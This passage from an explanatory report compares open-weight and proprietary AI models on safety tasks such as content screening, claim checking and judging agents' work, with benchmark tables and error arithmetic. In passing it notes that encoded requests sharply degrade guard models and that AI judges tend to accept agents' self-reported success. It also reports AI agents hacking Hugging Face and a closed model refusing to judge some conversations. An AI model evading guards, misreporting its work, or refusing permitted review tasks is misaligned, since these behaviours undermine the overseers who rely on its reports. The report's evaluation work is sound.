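# Open-weight safety and verification tools compared with proprietary AI models

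## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. People use these models to write and to code, and increasingly for safety work: screening forum messages, checking whether an answer is true, helping to prove that software does what it should, testing another model for bad behaviour, or reading server logs after a break-in. Some developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others, such as Anthropic with Claude, keep their proprietary models on servers they control and answer requests over the internet. A small platform or university lab that cannot afford a proprietary model, or does not want to depend on one, needs to know whether an open-weight model does these jobs well enough.

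### Weights, and what downloading them permits

When a developer publishes a model, it mainly publishes a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful output, and a fairly short piece of code then uses them to turn an input into an answer. Training is the expensive part. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result without paying for it.

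An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Users can run it on their own machines, which keeps sensitive data on site, and can keep an exact copy indefinitely. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples they choose. Licences differ in what they permit. OpenAI allows modification and redistribution of gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models from 2025, whereas Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models. Such conditions are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models, which the licence explicitly forbade.

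People often call all of this "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also asks for the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. With weights alone, one can change a model's behaviour but can't trace it back to the documents that produced it. The organisation's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget them. They could do this only because Ai2 had released the data and the intermediate versions of the model. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open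 releases and found none with the data recipe that the definition requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) gives Nemotron as an intermediate case, since Nvidia publishes much of its training data but not all of it.

A proprietary API model stays on its owner's servers. A customer's program sends requests to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Some owners also sell fine-tuning through the API, which gives customers part of what they could do with downloaded weights, but customers never receive the weights themselves.

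### Who holds the controls

A fair comparison has to include the systems that surround a hosted model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor traffic in real time and are themselves Claude models with special prompts or extra training. If a classifier flags a likely request for malware, for example, the system can add instructions that redirect the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. A slower layer summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, because an influence campaign may look harmless when each message is read alone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* adds penalties, from a warning to the loss of the account, and programmes through which vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards.

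These controls operate on a large scale and make mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, so roughly a tenth of the appeals succeeded. The number of mistaken bans could well be higher than 42,000, since some people who are wrongly banned will go elsewhere instead of appealing.

A downloaded model comes with none of this machinery. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that the company cannot add protections or revoke access after release, and that some developers will have to rebuild the protections OpenAI puts around its hosted products. OpenAI calls the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people will build the system.

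| Control | Proprietary API model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | The provider sets them | The developer sets them, but users can train them away |
| Filters on prompts and answers | The provider runs them and can tighten them at any time | The user installs them or goes without |
| Logs | The provider can keep them | The user keeps them, or nobody does |
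| Account bans | The provider | Nobody |
| Change of version | The provider, with or without notice | The user |
| Withdrawal | The provider can retire the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

Controlling an open model takes work. In the developer survey that Mozilla reports, 27% of respondents named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 24% named maintenance and updates.

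The row on versions matters because a provider can change the weights, the safety rules or the serving software without changing the address to which customers send their requests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that between March and June 2023 the share of GPT-4's code answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, with no change of version number. A change in formatting alone can cause such a drop, but a program that depends on the output would still break. Unannounced changes also affect safety work, because the model in a published evaluation may not be the one customers are getting, as *Silent Updates* (2026) notes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore rates a closed model as sufficient for evaluation research "only in principle". Providers also shut models down, and *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for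 Scientific Progress* (2026) finds that a third of the scientific papers that use closed models already depend on one that is no longer available.

Open weights solve this problem only for people who run the weights themselves, and many users instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a tiny request every hour to 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its next word. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the address has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked two of the hosting companies what had happened, but neither would share details.

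### Five jobs and three rivals

The safety tasks differ in what the tool must produce. In screening, a guard model reads a prompt or a response and decides whether it breaks a policy. Checking claims and work requires a verifier, which is any system that decides whether an answer, an action or a proof is correct. Researchers call the verifier a judge when it is a general language model with a suitable prompt. Proving code correct uses a proof checker, a program such as the Lean kernel that mechanically confirms every step, so the language model only has to find the proof. Auditing means examining a model for hidden or dangerous behaviour, sometimes by looking at its internal computations.

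The fifth is investigating attacks, where a stronger model can be less useful than a weaker one because of its safety filters. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model because questions about it set off the closed models' safety filters, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

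"As good as the proprietary model" can mean at least three things, and OpenAI offers an example of each. The first is its free moderation endpoint, which scores developers' text and images on a fixed set of harm categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that to build such classifiers, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns to imitate the labels without being given the policy's text. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but it must be retrained for each new policy.

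The second comparison is with the best model the public can pay for, prompted to do the safety task. In OpenAI's October 2025 comparison, this was gpt-5-thinking; today it would be something like Claude Fable 5.2. Customers can give such a model any policy they write, though running it on every message may cost more than a platform can afford.

An open-weight tool can also be compared with the system a company uses on its own products and does not sell. At OpenAI, this system is called Safety Reasoner. Small classifiers tuned for high recall first flag content that might belong to a sensitive domain such as biology, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed taxonomy. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power. The open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard implements the same approach, but outsiders can't run the two side by side, so they must rely on OpenAI's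 account of how closely they match. A tool that beats the free service may still fall well short of the internal system, and headlines about "matching closed models" rarely make clear which system was used for the comparison.

### Counting the errors

A guard can fail by letting harmful content through or by flagging harmless content. Recall is the share of harmful items that the tool catches. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either is low.

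If a guard with 80% recall and 98% specificity screens 10,000 messages, of which 7% are harmful, it catches 560 of the 700 harmful messages and misses 140. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,300 harmless ones, which is 186. So 560 of its 746 flags are correct, which gives a precision of about 75% and an F1 of about 77%.

Now suppose that only 0.1% of the messages are harmful, which for many services is probably closer to the truth. The guard is the same. It catches 8 of the 10 harmful messages and raises about 200 false alarms, so precision falls to about 4% and F1 to about 7%. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful content, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity,

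precision = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)).

To return to 75% precision at the lower rate, the guard would have to raise fewer than three false alarms in 9,990 harmless messages, a specificity of about 99.97%. Two guards that score similarly on a test set where half the items are harmful can therefore perform very differently in use, and F1 scores from test sets with different shares of harmful content are not comparable.

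Whether it is a serious problem that only 4% of flags are correct depends on what a flag triggers. If it triggers an account ban, 200 innocent people lose their accounts for every 8 offenders. If it only sends the message to a slower and better reviewer, as in OpenAI's two-stage arrangement, the filter works well because the reviewer reads 208 messages instead of 10,000, although the first stage has still missed two harmful ones. Most guards also have an adjustable threshold, so a developer can catch more harmful messages by accepting more false alarms. A fair test therefore fixes either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate and compares guards on the other.

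The same arithmetic works for a verifier, with "false" in place of "harmful". It fits audits and attack investigations less well, because nobody has a complete list of what there was to find.

### The general gap, and why it settles so little

Most people who ask how good open models are want a single number for how long they trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, computes this lag from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. The lag is the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its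 weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Raschka also points out that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind a company's internal systems is probably longer.

Bengio and colleagues gave a much larger figure in February. They put the closed models' lead at less than one year in their text and approximately one year in a chart caption. The chart uses 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI, which is old for this field, but its age may not fully explain the difference. Epoch AI once reported an average lag of three months on the same index, and it reports four months for the period since January 2026. The choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months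 on tests with secret questions. Perhaps developers of open models train towards the public tests more than their rivals do. Raschka's figures are the better guide to current general capability, though secret tests might show a longer lag.

Even a perfect figure of this kind would be an average over many skills, and the gap varies between them. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 leads at building web pages and is almost level with the best closed model at working in a computer terminal, but is clearly behind on professional knowledge work. On a test of finding several scattered facts in a text of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. This result matters to someone searching through months of server logs, who can ignore the one on web pages. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months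 behind on cyber* reports a lag in cybersecurity as a whole that is about twice as long as Raschka's general one.

Specialised training can also make a small model better at a safety task than a more capable general one. On OpenAI's internal test of applying several policies at once, the small gpt-oss-safeguard models were more accurate than gpt-5-thinking, which is far more capable overall. For many safety tasks, extra capability stops helping beyond a certain point. If two guard models both catch nearly everything they should on a forum, with a tolerable rate of false alarms, the forum gains little from using the more capable one. A three-month lag probably does the most damage when the task is to check the work of other AI systems, because that work may come from the models that are three months ahead.

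## Can open guard models screen content as well as proprietary systems?

For ordinary English posts and chat messages, the best open-weight models screen about as well as the proprietary models that anyone can pay to use, but they still perform worse than OpenAI's internal system, Safety Reasoner. Beyond that, the evidence is patchy. Most tests compare open guards only with each other, and the same guard's score can change by nearly ten points when a different tester writes its policy.

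### Fixed categories and written policies

Llama Guard from Meta, WildGuard from Ai2 and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba are classifiers with fixed categories. Like the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint, they learn from labelled examples instead of a written policy. Their developers train a small general language model further on many thousands of prompts and answers until it reproduces the labels, which mark each example as safe or unsafe and often name the kind of harm. The guard receives a message in a set template and outputs a short verdict, such as "unsafe" and a category. These classifiers cover only the categories their developers chose, and Google's ShieldGemma has just four.

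gpt-oss-safeguard works differently. It is a reasoning model, in sizes of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights, and it takes two texts: a policy and the content to judge. It first writes out how the policy applies and then gives a verdict, so a developer can check the reasoning. OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. Few safety datasets would have a label for that, but a moderator can describe it in a paragraph and revise the paragraph the next day. To train Safety Reasoner, from which this approach comes, OpenAI had the model label content under a policy and rewarded it when its label matched a human expert's.

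Some newer guards accept a written policy but skip the slow reasoning. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a model of 3 billion weights to which the operator puts the policy as a yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The model computes a raw score *z* for every possible next word, and the software keeps only the scores for "yes" and "no":

*s* = exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>no</sub>)).

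If *s* is above 0.5, the content counts as a violation, though the operator can move that threshold. The hard part is getting a small model to answer the specific question it was asked instead of saying "yes" to anything harmful. The technical report *Shieldstral* (2026) explains how Mistral had another model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one (for example, physical violence but not kidnapping). Mistral then trained Shieldstral to answer "yes" to the question about the broken rule and "no" to the question about the related rule. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that gives its verdict in the first word and adds an explanation only if a reviewer wants one.

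### OpenAI's test of its own guard

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) came out with gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. It compares the open guard with gpt-5-thinking and Safety Reasoner.

| Model | Who can use it | Several policies at once, accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Anyone | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Anyone | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
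| gpt-5-thinking | Customers | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner | OpenAI | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the guard training | Anyone | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The accuracy figures look very low mainly because of the scoring. OpenAI gave each model several policies with each text and counted the answer as correct only if the model was right under all of them. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, independently, would get all seven right only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

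OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If there were seven and the errors were independent, the larger open guard would have been right on 89.6% of individual decisions, gpt-5-thinking on 88.7% and the internal Safety Reasoner on 91.1%. The six-point gap between the open guard and Safety Reasoner would then be a gap of 1.5 points per decision. The open guard would still make about 17% more errors, enough for a large platform to notice.

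The other two tests require a single verdict per message. One uses a dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, and the other, ToxicChat, uses messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot. The open guard scores three points higher than the public model, gpt-5-thinking, on the 2022 set and one or two points lower on ToxicChat, so the two are about even overall. Safety Reasoner is well ahead of the open guard on the multi-policy test, slightly ahead on ToxicChat and level with it on the 2022 set. However, OpenAI wrote the policies for the multi-policy test and had trained both Safety Reasoner and the open guard to apply policies, so gpt-5-thinking was probably at a disadvantage there. gpt-5-thinking is also more than a year old.

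### Policies with exceptions

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a harder and more recent test from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, pairs 1,000 chatbot conversations with three policies each. The simplest policies have about 16 rules that a model can check one by one. The next level has about 29, including exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten it. Policies at the top level have about 33 rules and use an invented vocabulary that the policy defines, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety rules. The model has to list every rule the conversation breaks, about six on average. The main score averages the share of cases with a perfect list and the shares that come close, at three levels of tolerance.

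| Model | Weights | Simple rules | With exceptions | Invented vocabulary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 73.8 | 51.1 | 31.0 | 52.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 68.3 | 54.1 | 33.1 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 70.8 | 54.5 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Open | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 |

The large general-purpose open models score two points below the best closed one and cost much less to run than the most expensive models in the test. The gap is slightly wider if only perfect lists count, with both closed models at 35% and the open ones at 31% and 32%. These scores are too low for any of the models to enforce a long policy unsupervised.

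gpt-oss-safeguard does tolerably on simple rules and collapses once rules interact. But when the researchers asked it about one rule at a time, and set out the relevant exceptions beside the rule, its average rose to 52.4, against 55.5 for GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. So the guard can apply a rule but loses track of how many rules fit together. The remedy is expensive, since one conversation then takes 16 to 33 calls instead of one, and someone has to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule. A forum with eight plain rules can ignore the problem. A marketplace with a forty-page rulebook would do better with a large general model, open or closed.

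Two features of the test complicate the comparison. Closed models wrote the conversations and policies and determined the correct answers by majority vote. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels in a sample, but GPT-5.5 might still benefit from its similarity to GPT-5.4, which was one of the voters. Zhang and colleagues also left refusals out of the scores, although a refusal leaves a moderator without a verdict. GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of the conversations, presumably because the material triggered its safety training, while gpt-oss-safeguard-120b refused 0.5%.

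### Moderating Bluesky on one graphics card

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Naveed and colleagues, 2026) compares three open-weight models with four proprietary ones on 3,306 English text posts from the social network Bluesky. Bluesky's moderators had labelled some of the posts for rudeness, intolerance or threats, and the rest had no label. The researchers gave each model Bluesky's one-sentence definition of the offence and asked for a yes or no answer. The open-weight models were small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

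Recall was 81% to 97% for the open models and 72% to 98% for the proprietary ones. Specificity was 91% to 100% for the open models and 93% to 99% for the proprietary ones. These ranges overlap, but models within each group differ widely, so the choice of model matters more here than whether its weights are open. GPT-5 caught 98% of threats, OpenAI's small open gpt-oss-20b caught 94%, the open Qwen3 caught 81%, and the older proprietary GPT-4o caught 72%.

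The proprietary scores also reflect filtering outside the models. Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted three of the four proprietary models, runs its own content filter, which blocked 255 posts in the threat test before GPT-5 could answer. Chou and colleagues counted every block as a "yes". That is reasonable for a platform that cares only about the result, but it means the test compares open models alone with closed models plus a filter. In the rudeness test, the open model gpt-oss-20b exceeded its output limit on 43 posts, which the researchers dropped from the analysis.

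The Bluesky moderators and the two researchers who labelled the posts agreed with one another about rudeness on 83% to 92% of posts. The models agreed with the people about as often, which leaves little room to detect a better model. The recall and specificity figures for rudeness cover only the clear cases, where all three human labels agreed.

Even on clear cases, both models raise too many false alarms for any platform to let them delete posts unsupervised. In a sample of 4.3 million posts, the researchers found 26 with the label "rude". Moderators surely see only a fraction of the rude posts, but nearly all of the 4.3 million must be harmless. With a false-alarm rate of 9%, gpt-oss-20b would flag about 390,000 of the harmless posts, and GPT-5, at 6%, would flag about 260,000.

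A platform can send doubtful cases to people if the model's confidence helps predict its errors. Hu's *Safety-Flag* tested this in July 2026 on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public datasets. When people took over the half on which a model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%, averaged over six general-purpose open models. The best measure of confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. Anyone who runs a model themselves can see this probability, but OpenAI's API does not provide it for gpt-5.4-mini, one of two proprietary models Hu included for reference.

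The two proprietary models, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, did no better than the strongest open one, Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen, an old model by now, was right on 86.4% of items, compared with 85.6% for gpt-5.4-mini and 84.7% for gpt-4.1-mini. Qwen flagged 19% of harmless items and missed 9% of harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini did almost exactly the reverse. OpenAI's "mini" models are its cheap ones, which a small platform might buy, so these results don't show how the best closed models would do.

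### Why guard rankings disagree

The many rankings of dedicated guards largely disagree. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples from four public datasets. A Qwen guard with 4 billion weights caught the most harmful content, 84%, while the 12-billion-weight Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed up to 75%. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) tested 18 open guards, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached an F1 of 87% on prompts, which means it caught at least 76% of the harmful ones.

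The policy is probably part of the explanation. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so every tester has to write one. The workshop benchmark, for example, counts profanity as unsafe, so a guard whose policy permits swearing would lose points for following it. The effect is clear on ToxicChat. For the 20b model, OpenAI measured an F1 of 79.9% and Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, reports 79.8%, but Alibaba's team got 71.0% using the annotation rules for its own guard as the policy. OpenAI has since published some ready-made policies, but those in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) cover only the protection of teenagers.

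Guards with fixed categories have settings too. Qwen3Guard can label a message "controversial", and the tester decides whether that counts as unsafe. In the *YuFeng-XGuard* results, counting these messages as unsafe lowers the F1 of Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-weight version from 81.3% to 63.7% on ToxicChat, but raises it from 81.8% to 88.7% on Aegis. Averaged over ten datasets, the two options score within half a point of each other, so the average doesn't show how much the choice would change what users experience.

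Recall alone can also mislead, because a guard that flagged everything would have perfect recall. The workshop paper treats recall as the critical measure because a miss does more harm than a false alarm. But Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B, a general model prompted to moderate, missed only 8% of harmful items while flagging 85% of harmless ones.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* avoids this by showing recall and specificity side by side. The firm ran a range of open guards and OpenAI's free moderation endpoint on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It published every instruction it gave them, which makes the test unusually easy to check. It concluded that no guard is best for every use. Nvidia, which makes several of the guards tested, partnered on the project, although Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The headline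 score averages F1 scores that are not comparable, because about 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic and 44% of those in XSTest are unsafe.

The same guard can err towards missing harmful content in one test and towards false alarms in another. Hu found that ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items and raised relatively few false alarms, while Wu and colleagues found that it produced far more false alarms than misses. The two tests used different datasets, and perhaps different instructions. I would not rely on published error rates to predict how a guard will perform on a platform's own traffic. Testing it on a few hundred of the platform's messages, labelled by the platform's moderators, would be a better guide.

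Label quality also limits what benchmark comparisons can show. While building YuFeng-XGuard, Alibaba's team discarded about 10% of its data because its own labelling had reversed the original verdict. If public datasets differ this much on what counts as unsafe, a lead of two or three points on one of them is weak evidence that one model screens content better than another.

Mistral's Shieldstral, an open model with 3 billion weights, has the best reported scores among the small guards, with an average F1 of 84.9% on text. Its 84.1% on ToxicChat is higher than the 81.3% that OpenAI reported for its internal system, Safety Reasoner, but this does not show that Shieldstral is better, because the two companies used different policies. Mistral also trained Shieldstral on public safety datasets, with instructions adapted to each dataset's labelling conventions, which may help it on test messages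 from the same sources. Mistral compared Shieldstral only with other open guards, although its own free hosted classifier, Mistral Moderation 2, would have been an obvious proprietary model to include.

Shieldstral narrows the gap between the safety tools companies use internally and those they release. According to Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Mistral built it to screen its own training data and moderate its product Vibe. Outsiders can therefore download a tool that Mistral made for itself, whereas OpenAI released only a relative of Safety Reasoner.

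### Disguised text, agents and other languages

People trying to get past a guard write differently from the people in most test sets. Wu and colleagues included ten kinds of attack, and the most damaging was encoding the request to hide its meaning. The two strongest guards in the test, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and PolyGuard-8B, have F1 scores of 86% and 84% on chatbot answers overall, but 35% and 30% on answers to encoded requests. Mistral likewise warns that encoded text makes Shieldstral less reliable.

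A large proprietary model might recognize such disguises more often, since general capability helps with decoding. A large open model might too, but Wu and colleagues tested neither as a guard. Whatever model it uses, a hosted service has the advantage that its owner can watch for new disguises across all its customers and update the filter for everyone at once.

Guards trained on conversations also do badly at judging what an AI agent does on a computer. *BraveGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard caught 15.8% of the unsafe cases in one such test. After further training on agent behaviour, the BraveGuard version of the same model caught 63.9%, and its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 67%. That is still poor for a security control, but the researchers were able to improve the model because they had its weights.

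Open guard models vary widely in how well they screen multilingual prompts. On prompts from PolyGuard's multilingual test set, *YuFeng-XGuard* reports F1 scores of 86.6% for Qwen3Guard-8B on its strict setting, 82.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 62.4% for Llama Guard 4. Shieldstral supports twelve languages, but it scores 70.3% on another multilingual set of prompts, compared with 83.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. None of these comparisons includes a proprietary system, and the Bluesky study used only English, so it is unclear whether open models match proprietary ones in other languages.

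Open guard models may screen content less well in less common languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on a general-knowledge quiz in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the model averaged 80.9% overall but only 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that the quiz does not measure classification, but a model that understands a language poorly is unlikely to moderate content in it well.

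### Speed, cost and labelled examples

Checking every message with a guard model adds delay. Shieldstral needs to produce only one word and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning first, and OpenAI says this takes too much time and computing power to apply easily to all the content on a platform. OpenAI runs small classifiers first, and it also lets some content through while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, then steps in if there is a problem. Anyone can do the same with open models. Letting content through before the check finishes suits a forum, where a bad post can be removed after ten seconds, better than a chatbot that might be giving someone dangerous instructions.

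Smaller guards need not be much worse. YuFeng-XGuard's 0.6-billion-weight version averages 82.5% on prompts, against 82.8% for the version with 8 billion.

The cost comparison depends on what the platform would otherwise use. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so an open guard can't undercut it, and Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* states that users must host Shieldstral themselves. At high volume, a small guard on a graphics card the platform already owns will usually be cheaper than a large proprietary model billed per message. Published speeds are a rough guide at best, because Artificial Analysis timed the open guards on data-centre chips that few small platforms own and OpenAI's endpoint as a remote service.

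A platform with a long record of moderation decisions may do better to train its own classifier than to use any of these guards. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. This gives an advantage to large companies, which have the labels, but not to closed models as such. Chou and colleagues report that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on moderators' decisions from 15 Reddit communities. The fine-tuned models were 72% to 78% accurate and beat larger models without such training, including GPT-4o, by an average of 11.5%. A new forum has no such record, so it has to start with a written policy and collect labels as its moderators work.

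## Can open models check claims and other AI systems' work as well as closed ones?

The largest open-weight models check other AI systems' work nearly as well as the best closed ones. Small open models usually do much worse unless they were trained for the specific task. In fact-checking, results depend so heavily on the evidence a model receives that the choice of search tool can matter more than the choice of model.

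### How a model reaches a verdict

A judge is a general model prompted to decide whether a piece of work meets a criterion, often called a rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant with a hidden instruction to keep passwords and keys secret and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses but cites the rule as its reason. This violates the criterion that the assistant must not disclose its hidden instructions, but the judge wrongly treats the refusal as proof that the assistant met the criterion.

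A trained verifier does the same job after further training on verdicts. SCI-Verifier, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes a scientific question, a reference answer and a new answer, and checks whether the two answers are equivalent. This is hard because the same formula can be written in many ways. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first trained the model to imitate short pieces of reasoning from larger models, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and penalise long outputs.

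A reward model provides the signal for training another model. It traditionally scores each answer and needs only to give better answers higher scores, whereas a verifier must determine whether an answer is correct. The categories overlap because a developer can use any verdict as a reward by counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. If the judge in the example is monitoring the assistant, nobody looks at the conversation in which the assistant leaked the rule. If the judge's verdicts are used as rewards, training makes the assistant more likely to leak the rule again.

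### Judging the work of agents

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 questions of this kind and compared their answers with human verdicts. About two-thirds of the questions concern research reports, which average 7,000 tokens. The rest concern records of coding agents at work, which average 49,000. Each model is scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria and the share of unmet criteria that it identifies correctly. Random guessing scores 50%.

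| Judge | Weights | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 90.8% | 83.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Human annotators | – | 94.5% | 90.5% |

Kimi K2.6 ranks second on research reports and fourth on coding agents. On coding, it trails GPT-5.4 by five points, a substantial gap that means about 50% more errors, but it is within a point of Claude Opus 4.7. Open and closed developers have both released stronger models since.

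The small open models nearly keep up on reports but fall far behind on coding. Qwen3.5-9B is four points behind Kimi on reports and thirteen behind on coding. On whether a coding agent had used its tools properly, gpt-oss-20b scored 59%, not much better than chance. A coding record is several times longer than a report, and the relevant evidence may be scattered over many steps. A safety monitor for agents has to read this kind of record, so an open one will probably need to be a large model or a specially trained one.

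Specialized training can make a small open model much better at judging other AI systems' work. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 1,019 recorded attempts by agents to complete tasks on a computer or phone. The closed Claude Opus 4.8 was right about success or failure in 89.7% of cases, the large open Kimi-K2.5 in 85.9%, and the small open Qwen3.5-9B in 76.7%. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on nearly 100,000 examples, keeping only attempts on which several strong judges agreed. The resulting model, OS-Shepherd-9B, was right in 86.1% of cases, matching the average of the 17 closed judges tested.

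That average includes old and cheap models such as GPT-4o, so matching it is far from matching the best. On the 284 hardest attempts, OS-Shepherd-9B scored 60.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%. Neither figure is impressive, because about 70% of these attempts were failures and a judge that always answered "failure" would have done as well as Opus. The share of failures caught is a more useful measure. OS-Shepherd-9B caught 58% of the hard failures, Kimi-K2.5 caught 42%, and Qwen3.5-9B caught 14% before the training. But OS-Shepherd-9B also wrongly rejected 34% of the hard successes, compared with 16% for Kimi-K2.5.

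Most judges in the test leaned the other way and accepted failed attempts, probably because they rely on the agent's own account. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 23% of verdicts changed, but changes to the screenshots altered only 5% to 7%. Judges are therefore likely to accept an attempt if the agent says it succeeded. Adding judges barely helped, because they tended to misjudge the same attempts. A vote among the top three was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone. Sun and colleagues suggest weighting verdicts by the judges' confidence instead, which is easier with access to a model's output probabilities.

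OS-Shepherd-9B is much cheaper to use than Opus 4.8. Judging 51,200 attempts, which Sun and colleagues describe as a modest training run, would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Without the small model, many university labs could probably judge only a sample of the attempts.

SCI-Verifier had reported a similar result in September 2025. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.3% on 2,500 scientific answers, compared with 84.9% for GPT-5 and 74.5% for an ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size. The lead over GPT-5 was 34 answers, and GPT-5 was seven points ahead in chemistry. Zheng and colleagues took their training and test examples from the same collection, which probably helped their model learn which answers their annotators counted as equivalent.

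### Invented citations, and a score for verifiers that flag everything

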